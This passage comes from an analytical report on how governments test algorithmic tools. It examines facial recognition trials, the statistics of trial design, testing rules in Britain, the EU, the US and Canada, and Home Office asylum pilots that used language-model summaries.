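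The London Policing Ethics Panel had pointed out that the force could have measured false positives and misses in a simulation with volunteers. Berlin had used a watchlist of volunteers. The Metropolitan Police ran a volunteer-only trial in April 2019, after the ten public deployments, and its evaluators told the researchers that it held only limited lessons for policing. A test without real suspects cannot measure how useful the tool is to police, but that does not explain why the force measured error rates on the public first. Mixing research with police work also caused confusion on the street, because someone who avoids the cameras is declining to take part in research, but an officer may find that suspicious.

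The force chose not to comment on a draft of the review and then, according to Thompson, attacked the published findings. It kept using the technology, and by 2024–25 only about one alert in 200 was wrong. Biometric Update's *London police mark 1K arrests through live facial recognition* reports more than 1,000 arrests since the start of 2024. It also reports the force's comment that these offenders might otherwise have remained at large. A trial that compared policing with and without the technology could have shown how many of them would have remained at large without it.

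### The London rail trial

Before its trial began, British Transport Police wanted to evaluate how effective live facial recognition was on the railways, how it affected public safety and how the public responded (Jacques, 2025, *BTP to trial use of live facial recognition at stations*). On its page about the pilot, the force set out no target for any of these and no comparison, such as similar stations without cameras. For evidence of accuracy, it relied on the National Physical Laboratory test that two other forces had commissioned.

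British Transport Police deployed facial recognition cameras in London 18 times between February and July 2026. Carter (2026) reports in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that equipment hire and staffing cost £320,786, and that the only alert was false. Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, said that success for police "trying to catch people means people being caught".

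One false alert in more than 500,000 faces is an excellent result. The absence of correct alerts is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist walked past, either by chance or because the force put up signs and published each deployment online beforehand. Or the software may have missed people who were on it, because its threshold was high or the cameras were badly placed. The force could test for this by adding police staff to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

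The poor yield was clear well before the end of the trial. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported in June that the force had scanned over 330,000 faces without a correct alert. On 10 August, the force announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* that it was extending the trial to November and to Underground stations. It had promised a full assessment when the pilot was complete, so the extension also delayed that assessment.

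A police force can reasonably move cameras that lead to no arrests, but it should first write down how many arrests would make the new locations worthwhile. Otherwise it can keep extending the trial until there is an arrest and then call the trial a success.

### The Western Australian trial

Police in Western Australia ran a larger trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. The table compares its final figures, from WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, with those from the two London trials. The Croydon figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* and Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*.

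| | London rail | Croydon | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 18 | 24 | 100 |
| Faces scanned | over 500,000 | over 470,000 | 1,380,882 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Arrests | 0 | 173 | 122 |
| Arrests per deployment | 0 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Published comparison | none | same months a year earlier | none |

The Western Australian software produced 292 alerts, of which 3% were wrong. Half of the alerts (146) identified registered sex offenders, and officers then spoke to them. These conversations may have protected somebody if an offender was breaking a condition of their release or registration. But a person on the register is not necessarily wanted, and the force's breakdown does not give the number who had broken a condition.

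The number of faces scanned is also a poor guide to benefit. Three deployments at the Perth Royal Show accounted for 16% of the faces scanned in the trial, but only 5% of the alerts and only three arrests.

WA Police Force said it would assess the trial against "set performance measures" but did not list them on its trial page. Its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) promised a review of false alerts and demographic patterns after each deployment but described no comparison group. With 79 arrests made and more than a month to go, the police commissioner, Col Blanch, was already praising the trial as a success. He said it had deterred crime and tangibly increased community safety, according to 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026). Arrest figures cannot show deterrence because they do not count people who were deterred from offending. To show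 it, the force would need to compare crime in similar places with and without cameras.

The force also did not involve outsiders early. The Office of the Information Commissioner WA (2026) stated that it had no input into the design. The force is now evaluating the trial internally, and by early December 2026 it did not appear to have announced whether it would keep the cameras.

Its evidence on bias came largely from British and American laboratories. The British study it cited gave results for Asian, Black and white recruits, so those results are weak evidence of how the software treats Aboriginal Australians.

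### How many cases a trial needs

If a tool makes no errors in n cases, its true error rate may still be as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small and falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tool with a true rate above 3/n would therefore get through n cases without an error less than one time in 20. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without an error. That many are needed for each group, because a sample of mostly white men provides little evidence about how the tool performs on Black women.

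The same rule applies to benefits. If a rail camera trial of that size produced more than three arrests on average, the chance of getting none would be less than 5%. Three arrests for £320,786 is about £107,000 each, so the true cost per arrest under those conditions was probably at least that high.

Comparing two groups takes far more cases. Besides using the 5% significance level, testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). With error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people they need in each group is about

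7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 7.85 comes from choosing a 5% significance level and 80% power. Telling an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% therefore requires 7.85 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 people per group. On average, there would be 24 errors in one group and 47 in the other.

When errors are rare, detecting that one group's error rate is twice another's takes about 24 errors in the group with the lower rate, however low that rate is, so a more accurate tool needs a bigger trial. The Western Australian software produced 6.5 false alerts per million faces. To distinguish that rate from one twice as high, the force would have needed to scan about 3.6 million faces in each group, but it scanned fewer than 1.4 million altogether.

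If 4% of those faces belonged to Aboriginal people, and the software wrongly flagged them at five times the rate of everyone else, a test on nine false alerts would still detect the difference less than half the time. The force was right to monitor false alerts by ethnicity, but nine were too few to show that the software treated people equally.

A live trial can more easily show that false alerts are rare enough in every group. If a group has 3,000 independent scans and no false alert, its false alert rate is very probably within the College of Policing's limit of one per 1,000. The evaluator has to know how many people from each group walked past, and South Wales Police did not know this. British Transport Police keeps its CCTV footage for 31 days, so an evaluator could estimate each group's share from a sample, though judging ethnicity by eye is unreliable.

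Scans are not always independent. A commuter who passes the same cameras 20 times adds much less information than 20 strangers, because if the software doesn't mistake the commuter for someone on the watchlist on Monday, it probably won't on Tuesday. Half a million scans at railway stations may therefore provide much less information than scans of half a million different people.

Testers can usually compare error rates between groups better in a laboratory, where they can generate enough errors to study. A police force can then design its live trial to measure benefit, which takes far fewer cases.

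### What a sound design contains

A trial first needs a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. A police force might predict that a team with cameras will arrest twice as many people on the watchlist per shift as the same team without cameras, and will wrongly stop no more than one person every ten shifts.

The force should also choose its main outcome in advance. In Croydon, total offences fell by 10.5%, and the Metropolitan Police highlighted the category with the biggest fall, offences against women and girls, which fell by 21%. Some types of crime will always fall more than others, so if the force picked this one after seeing the results, the 21% probably overstates what the cameras did. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the force has not released the full evaluation, which might show whether it did so.

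Arrests are a reasonable main outcome if the force counts those made for whatever put the person on the watchlist. An evaluator should record these separately and follow them to see how many lead to a charge. In the earlier London trials, officers sometimes stopped people over a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for a lesser one. Fussey and Murray thought the lesser offence would probably not have put them on the watchlist.

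For the comparison, the force could list its shifts and choose at random which ones get cameras. On the others, the same number of officers would look for the same people by ordinary means, such as visiting their last known address. Suppose officers made 1.2 arrests per shift with cameras, as in Western Australia, and 0.6 without. A trial would need about 40 shifts of each kind to detect the difference, or more if arrests varied a lot from place to place. If officers made 0.9 arrests per shift without cameras, the trial would need over 180 of each. The Western Australian force ran 100 deployments, so with a similar number of shifts without cameras it could probably have detected a doubling of arrests.

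A force could also randomise the watchlist. It would always include the most dangerous suspects, add a random half of the rest, and count how many people in each half it arrested by any means over the next three months. If it normally arrested 30% of them and the cameras raised this to 35%, it would need about 1,400 people in each half to detect the difference. The comparison would show how many of the people caught on camera would soon have been found anyway. Amsterdam could not make this kind of comparison because its model replaced caseworkers during the pilot.

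Stopping rules need numbers. The Western Australian equality assessment allowed officers to halt a deployment if they noticed "degradation or anomalies", which leaves a lot to their judgment. A force could instead suspend a trial after a set number of wrongful stops. It also needs a rule for ending a trial that achieves nothing. In the rail trial, the rule could have been to test the cameras on police staff after ten deployments without a correct alert, and to end the trial if the cameras recognised the staff reliably.

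Evaluators need a stricter rule for declaring success early. If they test the results at the 5% level at five equally spaced points and stop as soon as they find a significant difference, their chance of reporting a benefit or harm that does not exist rises to about 14%. They can avoid this by waiting until the end of the trial or requiring stronger evidence at each earlier test.

Finally, the evaluator should not run the tool or answer to the people who do. Fussey and Murray had outside funding and good access, but they observed only the last six of ten deployments, which was too late to shape the trial. An evaluator who joins at the start can control the random allocation, check the alert logs and publish the result whatever it is.

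### Whether police can run randomised trials

A force with a few camera vans already leaves most places without them on any given day, so choosing at random between places with an equal need withholds nothing extra. This answers the objection that withholding a useful tool leaves dangerous people free. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, has warned that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). The objection also assumes that the cameras work, which the rail trial gave no reason to believe at those stations.

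Another ethical objection is that passers-by have not agreed to take part in an experiment. They have not agreed to an ordinary police deployment either, and randomising the shifts does not increase the amount of scanning. Still, their lack of consent strengthens the case for measuring errors on volunteers first, so that the force scans the public only to learn what it cannot learn from volunteers.

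The practical objections are more serious. Officers talk to each other, wanted people move between areas, and senior officers may override the random schedule for urgent matters. Police have nevertheless run such trials with body-worn cameras. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens’ Complaints Against the Police* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015) reports a trial in Rialto, California, that randomly assigned 988 shifts to run with or without cameras. Officers were about twice as likely to use force on shifts without them.

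*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports a larger trial, which randomly assigned more than 2,200 officers in Washington, DC, to wear a camera or not. It found no statistically significant effect on the use of force or on complaints. Officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, which may have hidden some of the effect, but an effect as large as Rialto's would have been hard to miss. A police department that had relied on the smaller trial might have expected far too large an effect.

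Some benefits are too rare for a live trial to detect. No police force could run enough shifts to learn whether cameras help it catch terrorists. A force can still measure how reliably the cameras recognise volunteers on a test watchlist, and it can limit their use against terrorism to times when it has specific intelligence about a threat.

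## What courts and governments now require before use

Britain, the European Union, Canada and the US federal government all require public bodies to examine at least some AI tools before use. None requires a randomised comparison that would show whether street cameras help the police catch anyone. The rules differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the public gets to see. Several of the most demanding rules had not taken effect by December 2026.

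### The ruling on London's cameras

In April 2026, the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. In February 2024, the system had mistaken Thompson for his brother near London Bridge, and officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The claimants argued that the policy left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for, according to the official summary of the ruling, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Bridges had won on a similar point in 2020.

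The judges dismissed the claim. The policy allows live face matching only at hotspots for crime or missing people, for protective security, and where the police have specific intelligence that someone they are looking for is likely to be there. It also sets out who can go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise and oversee deployments. South Wales Police had no such criteria when Bridges sued.

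The ruling leaves the duty to test software for bias as it was after the Bridges case. The claimants brought no challenge under the equality duty and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. William Page, a legal academic writing for the law blog Inforrm, notes that they had "no more than faintly asserted" the equality point and calls this a missed opportunity. The judges also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how effective they were, because the reports did not help decide whether the policy was lawful. A police force can therefore win a case like this without producing evidence that its cameras work.

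Thompson's experience also points to a gap in the usual tests. The National Physical Laboratory's recruits were not chosen for their resemblance to people on the watchlist, so the error rates it measured give little idea of how often the software confuses brothers. A force could measure this by recruiting siblings and putting one of each pair on a test watchlist.

Thompson has said he intends to appeal, but an appeal on the same grounds would not bring the duty to test before the judges either. For now, the equality duty is the main legal reason for a British police force to test for bias. A force cannot waive the duty, but it can do the testing itself or use an independent tester, and it does not have to publish the test.

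### The planned British law

The Home Office set out its plans on 4 November 2026 in its response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). It intends to pass a law covering police and other public bodies that use face matching and similar technologies, with an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The promised requirement for independent bias tests would go further than the equality duty, which lets a force do the testing itself. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) adds that the government wants systems to be based on sound science, properly evaluated and continually reviewed.

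The government has not settled important details, such as which threshold the bias tests must use, whether forces must publish the results and whether anyone could exempt a tool. Publication matters because without it readers could not correct official summaries like the Home Office's own announcement. The Home Office described its new algorithm for retrospective searches as "without bias", although the laboratory had found, in a report that is now public, that Idemia's program missed significantly more Black women than Black men at one very strict threshold.

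William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would determine "the efficacy and acceptability" of each technology, how national standards would emerge, and whether the new body would have enough resources. His question about efficacy matters most for a tool like the London rail cameras, which could easily pass a bias test, because nobody outside the force would be responsible for assessing whether they were worth using.

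PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), a response from a Northumbria University research project, proposed a stricter system that would sort uses into low, medium and high risk. For a high-risk use, a police force would need prior permission from an independent regulator and could use only technology that was already certified. Each certificate would have to state the threshold and the kind of photographs for which it was valid. The government's proposed watchdog would have less control, because it would ask a court to stop a force only in extreme cases, after the force had failed to comply.

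The government plans to include the new framework in its Police Reform Bill. Ministers had not yet introduced the bill in Parliament when Webster replied, so neither the promised testing requirement nor the watchdog was in force in December 2026. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether police technologies deliver their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee could put the missing question to ministers while they are still drafting the bill.

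### Live face matching in immigration enforcement

On 8 October 2026, the Home Office published version 2.3 of its policy on face matching by Immigration Enforcement, the part of the department that finds and removes people with no right to stay. The policy covers administrative breaches of immigration law as well as crimes, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Officials must justify each use and restrict the watchlist, and they may not take enforcement action on an alert alone. The rules also include accuracy thresholds, according to McConvey's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026).

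An earlier version of the Home Office's policy, *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, set the match threshold at 0.64, the level at which the National Physical Laboratory had found no false matches with NEC's software. It also required a seeding test with staff volunteers at the start of a deployment.

The limit on false alerts was much less demanding. The policy allowed up to one per 1,000 people, but it also cited the laboratory's finding of one per 6,000 at the looser threshold of 0.60, with a watchlist of 10,000 pictures. With a watchlist of 1,000, the figure was one per 60,000. The false alert rate could therefore have risen to between six and sixty times the laboratory's figures before it broke the limit. The limit also applied only to the overall rate. If 5% of passers-by belonged to one ethnic group, the system could wrongly flag one in 50 of them and nobody else, and still stay within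 the limit.

Version 2.0 left the police force that owned the equipment to carry out scientific bias testing "when necessary". Immigration Enforcement can reasonably rely on someone else's tests. But under the Bridges ruling, it must still satisfy itself that those tests cover its own use, including its watchlists, which may contain a very different mix of nationalities from a police watchlist.

Even a correct match can lead officers to stop the wrong person if the record attached to the photograph is wrong. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, pointed to earlier errors in the government's digital visa records and warned that the same databases could lead officers to stop people wrongly. Testing the software would not reveal such errors. Before a deployment, the department could check a random sample of watchlist entries against the full case files. By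 the statistical rule of three, finding no mistakes in 300 entries would suggest that fewer than about 1% of the list was wrong.

The rules are in use, but they are departmental policy rather than an act of Parliament, so the Home Office can rewrite them itself. In its *IE LFR Legal Mandate 2.0*, the Home Office bases the power to use the cameras on implied powers in a 1971 immigration law.

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must also publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The form has space for performance figures, but the standard does not require any particular test or result. Departments can withhold sensitive information, and the standard is not mandatory for local police forces. It is government policy rather than a statutory requirement, and departments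 were slow to follow it. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that they had published only 33 records by that January.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed testing rules of the four jurisdictions, but it makes suppliers do most of the work. It classes many tools for policing, immigration and public benefits as high-risk, and Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have been one. Before selling or providing such a tool, the supplier must choose measures and thresholds, then test the tool against them. The data it uses must adequately represent the people concerned, and the supplier must check the data for bias. The instructions for the deployer must state how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

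For most high-risk tools, the supplier then checks its own compliance. Some biometric tools need an outside assessment, especially where the supplier has not followed recognised technical standards. A city that builds its own tool counts as the supplier, so Amsterdam would have checked its own compliance.

A public deployer must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a tool. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the tool, who could be affected, how it might harm them, how officials will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case. It must notify the regulator of the result but does not have to measure any error rates. For example, an official could honestly complete the assessment by writing that the tool might wrongly flag migrants, without finding out how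 often this happens.

The act also allows tests in real-world conditions before a tool is ready for the market. The regulator must approve the supplier's plan, and the test can normally last up to six months. People must give informed consent, and the supplier must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's output. A police test can go ahead without consent if asking for it would defeat the test's purpose, but the test must not have any negative effect on the people involved, which makes it close to a shadow run. These are good safeguards, but a supplier that has completed the ordinary checks can skip the test, and a public body can then use the tool on people without their consent.

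Public bodies must register their use of high-risk AI tools in an EU database. Much of the database is public, but entries for policing and immigration go in a restricted section. A national regulator can allow a tool to be used before the supplier has finished the compliance checks, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases, police can start using the tool and request this permission afterwards.

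Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of tool discussed here. The bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids police to use live face matching in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, national law must allow it and a court or independent authority must authorise each use. Another forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality, and both bans apply however accurate the tool is.

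### The US memorandum

In the United States, the main federal rule is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It does not cover state and local police forces or national security systems.

A federal agency must test a high-impact tool before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. If the supplier will not share its code or data, the agency must find another method, such as sending the tool test cases and recording what comes back. This is a sensible answer to the supplier secrecy in the Bridges case. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, expected benefits, data and effects on civil rights. Someone who did not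 help develop the tool must review the assessment, but that person can work for the same agency.

The previous memorandum, from 2024, explicitly required agencies to assess a tool's effects on equity and to reduce any algorithmic discrimination they found. The 2025 version dropped that requirement. Civil rights law still applies, but an agency could follow the 2025 testing rule without calculating separate error rates for each group.

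An agency's chief AI officer can waive any minimum practice by finding, in writing, that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. The officer can also exempt a small, temporary pilot. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument about trials.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the tools. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published an inventory that listed Mobile Fortify, an app with which immigration officers photograph people and search for a match, as both high-impact and deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using it since May 2025, but the app's impact assessment was still in progress. This was not necessarily a breach, since the deadline had not passed, but ICE had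 used a face matching tool on the public for months before finishing the document meant to come first. The inventory let outsiders notice the problem, though one app is too little to judge how well agencies comply.

### Canada's peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers tools that make or help make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. The department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates the tool's impact from one to four. It must publish the assessment and, before launch, test the data and the model for unintended bias.

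At least one qualified expert must review a tool at level two or three, and at least two must review a tool at level four. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the tool goes into use. Reviewers can come from a university, another public body or a firm the department hires. Of these rules in force, only Canada's regularly requires both an outside opinion and its publication before use.

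Peer review is not a test, because a reviewer may find the department's documents reasonable without running the tool on a single case. The department also answers the questions that set the impact level, so it has some influence over how much scrutiny it gets. But it cannot exempt itself from the directive, which comes from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. The Treasury Board must also approve any tool at level four.

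### How the rules compare

The table sets the main rules against the eight items that advocates of independent testing ask for, with publication on a separate line.

| | UK equality duty | Planned UK law | EU AI Act, high-risk tools | US memorandum | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and pass mark | No | Undecided | Supplier sets both | Purpose and expected benefit | Purpose only |
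| 2. Data that resemble coming cases | If reasonable | Undecided | Yes | Yes | Data quality checks |
| 3. Error rates by group, at the threshold in use | Reasonable check for bias | Bias test, threshold undecided | Where appropriate | No | Bias test, no set measure |
| 4. Comparison with existing process | No | Undecided | No | No | No |
| 5. Shadow run | No | Undecided | Only for some police tests | No | No |
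| 6. Live pilot with stopping rules | No | Undecided | Pilot optional | Pilot optional | No |
| 7. Independent check | Optional | Yes, for bias | Some biometric tools | Reviewer inside the agency | Yes, from level two |
| Publication | No | Undecided | Partial, less for police | Inventory and waivers | Assessment and review |
| 8. Retesting after changes | Continuing duty | Continuing review | After substantial changes | Monitoring and periodic review | Updated assessment |
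| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Mostly from December 2027 | Yes | Yes |

Row four is the most striking because a body can comply with every rule in force without finding out whether the tool does better than the officials it assists. Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers, but none of these rules would have required it to.

The equality duty is closest to the view that a deployer can start after reasonable enquiries, although Bridges made those enquiries more demanding. The US memorandum requires testing first, but its waivers, pilot exemption and internal reviewers bring it closer to the same view. Canada's directive and the planned British law are closer to the view that tools should be measured first, with someone independent involved. The AI Act combines two views by requiring measurement before use, mostly by the supplier, and banning a few uses however well they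 perform.

### Whether the rules produce evidence

One objection to all these rules is that a public body can satisfy them by writing documents. The AI Act's rights assessment is the clearest example, because an official can complete it without testing the tool. Research on procurement supports the objection. For example, Kuehnert and colleagues found that many suppliers' forms contained no performance results.

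*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar gap earlier, at the procurement stage. Governments endorse principles such as human oversight, but buyers rarely turn them into tender requirements, so the supplier decides how officials will work with the tool. An override button can then be useless because the screen is confusing or officials have too little time. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens, though the UK visa officers with a few minutes per application fit the description.

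Abbasi and colleagues propose turning each principle into a contract clause that the buyer can test. For human oversight, the contract could require that an official can override every recommendation, and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Before accepting the tool, the buyer would have typical staff use it on realistic cases. An auditor could use the log to measure how often officials correct the tool, which the Home Office could not easily do from its visa files.

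This works only if the tool goes through a tender. Johnson and co-authors interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for a 2025 paper on how cities buy AI, and found that long-standing purchasing rules largely determine which tools get scrutiny and who has a say over them. A free trial, a small purchase or a new AI feature in software the city already owns can avoid the formal process. A testing rule will cover these tools if it applies before their first use on a real case rather than when a body signs a contract.

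Paperwork can still be useful when it commits someone to a claim others can check. Edgell's review for South Wales Police used the wrong statistics, but because he wrote down his figures, Bridges's lawyers and the judges could see what was missing. If a published form had to include each group's error rate, a blank would show that nobody had measured it.

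## What trials of language models in casework have measured

In April 2025, the Home Office published a comparison of officials who used an AI tool and officials who did not, although none of these rules requires such a comparison. It covered two tools for asylum claims, both built on language models. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises official policy notes about the claimant's country. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much time the tools saved, but little evidence of whether officials made the right decisions.

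### The asylum pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots that ran between May and December 2024 in four decision-making units, two for each tool. The Home Office chose units that were available and does not report assigning officials at random, so the officials given a tool may already have been faster than the others.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
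|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Minutes saved per case | 23 | 37 |
| Survey respondents who would keep using it | 65% of 26 | 54% of 39 |
| Effect on decision quality | None found | None found |

Officials logged their own cases. Those with a summary spent 23 minutes less reviewing a transcript than those without, a 32% reduction, which implies about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without.

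Technical specialists read every summary before officials used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected claimants, but it means the pilot tested the software together with an expert check. The 23 minutes also exclude the specialists' time. If a specialist needed half an hour to compare each summary with its transcript, the whole procedure took longer with the tool than without it.

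### Time, satisfaction and correct decisions

Public bodies often emphasize the time AI tools save. Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister promised AI would save "thousands of days" of staff time at the Ministry of Justice. But a tool that saves time may not satisfy staff, and even one that does both may not improve their decisions.

In the asylum pilots, the search tool saved more time than the summaries, yet a smaller share of its users wanted to keep it. Most of the 26 people who answered the survey about the summaries said the tool helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. About six were not fully confident in the information the summaries contained. In the second phase, only six of 45 officials answered, so the Home Office left their responses out.

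Assessors measured quality by reviewing a sample of decisions from both groups. The Home Office says that similar proportions were judged sound and that none of the faults related to the summaries, but it gives neither the proportions nor the number of decisions reviewed. Even a review of all 429 cases in the summary pilot could have reliably detected only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more. The Home Office's conclusion that the tool "did not impact on decision quality" is therefore too strong. The pilot makes a very large effect unlikely, at least when specialists have removed the bad summaries first.

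The quality ratings were also unreliable. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) examined Calibre, the system that records them. Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office got 62% for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. In the year to March 2025, which covers the pilots, about half of the decisions in routine samples were satisfactory. When senior caseworkers checked technical specialists' work on decisions that year, they found 28% of it satisfactory. Even if decisions made with and without the tool were about equally good, many in both groups may have been poor.

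Appeal outcomes would provide a more independent measure, because a tribunal can hear from the claimant about a fact the official overlooked. They would be incomplete, since people granted asylum have no reason to appeal. Tuckett also found that, since a change of computer system, the Home Office had been unable to give decision-making units data on the outcomes of their appeals.

### What happened after the pilots

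The Home Office had introduced the search tool in all its asylum units by July 2025. Tuckett found that its effectiveness and reliability "were varied". In the inspectorate's survey that summer, 40% of the 137 decision-makers who gave a view agreed that the AI tools they had used made them more productive, and 28% disagreed. However, some had used other software, including tools that the Home Office does not allow for this work.

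The summary tool went live on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, the minister, Norris, had answered an MP's question about error rates with the figures from the 2024 pilot (*Asylum*, 2026). The evaluation had recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely in the early stages and evaluating them fully afterwards.

Some later results became public because of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions. It relied mainly on ministers' answers and freedom of information replies. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the results of checks by Home Office specialists between April and July 2026. Of 203 summaries, 45 (22%)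 failed a first review. The specialists reviewed 56 a second time, and 30 failed again (15% of the 203).

The Open Rights Group compares these figures with the pilot's 9%, but the specialists applied a different standard in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the current standard, under which a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score for this does not make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The new failure rate may therefore exclude some of the most harmful faults while including summaries that are merely unhelpful.

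The Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The small share matters less than whether the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random and what happens to the summaries that nobody checks. The published accounts do not establish that the choice was random. If it was, the true failure rate at first review was probably between 17% and 28%, however many summaries there were. In the pilot, specialists removed the faulty summaries before officials used them, but officials now get summaries without that check. If 15% of 70,000 were unfit for use, that would be about 10,000 summaries.

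Officials can report bad summaries to an inbox, but Illingworth found that the inbox had received only seven reports in four months. Given how many summaries failed the specialists' review, officials are probably either missing most faults or not reporting them. By August, the specialists had stopped testing the search tool.

It is also unclear whether the minutes saved have made the asylum system faster. The Open Rights Group calculated that officials made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staff turnover or a change in priorities could explain both, so the figures do not show that the tools slowed officials down. But a ministry that wants quicker decisions should measure the whole wait as well as the time spent on one task.

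In October, the borders inspectorate asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its inspections for the following year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office said it was committed to publishing updated evaluations.

### Changing one detail and comparing the summaries

The asylum pilots were too small to show whether the summaries served some groups of claimants worse than others. A tester can investigate this without more claimants by changing one characteristic in a record and comparing the summaries of the two versions. Rickman (2025) used this method at the London School of Economics in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*.

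Rickman used social workers' descriptions of the needs of older people in one London borough. He excluded any that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's sex changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. A language model, Meta's Llama 3, then rewrote each description with the sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences differed in number or length, not counting words such as "man" and "woman", which left 617 pairs.

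Four models summarised both versions of each description at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two were from 2019 (Google's T5 and Meta's BART) and two from 2024 (Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3). Because the two versions contained the same facts, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure, while Gemma showed the most. Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health for men than for women, and 8% more related to mental health. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. The differences were modest on average, but some individual pairs differed sharply. In one, the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman was "independent and able to maintain her personal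 care". In another, the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications".

Rickman also searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original record, and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million opportunities. The models therefore rarely invented an illness. Gemma's summaries differed mainly because they left out details about women, which a test that looks only for false statements would mostly miss.

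#### Why the method suits text

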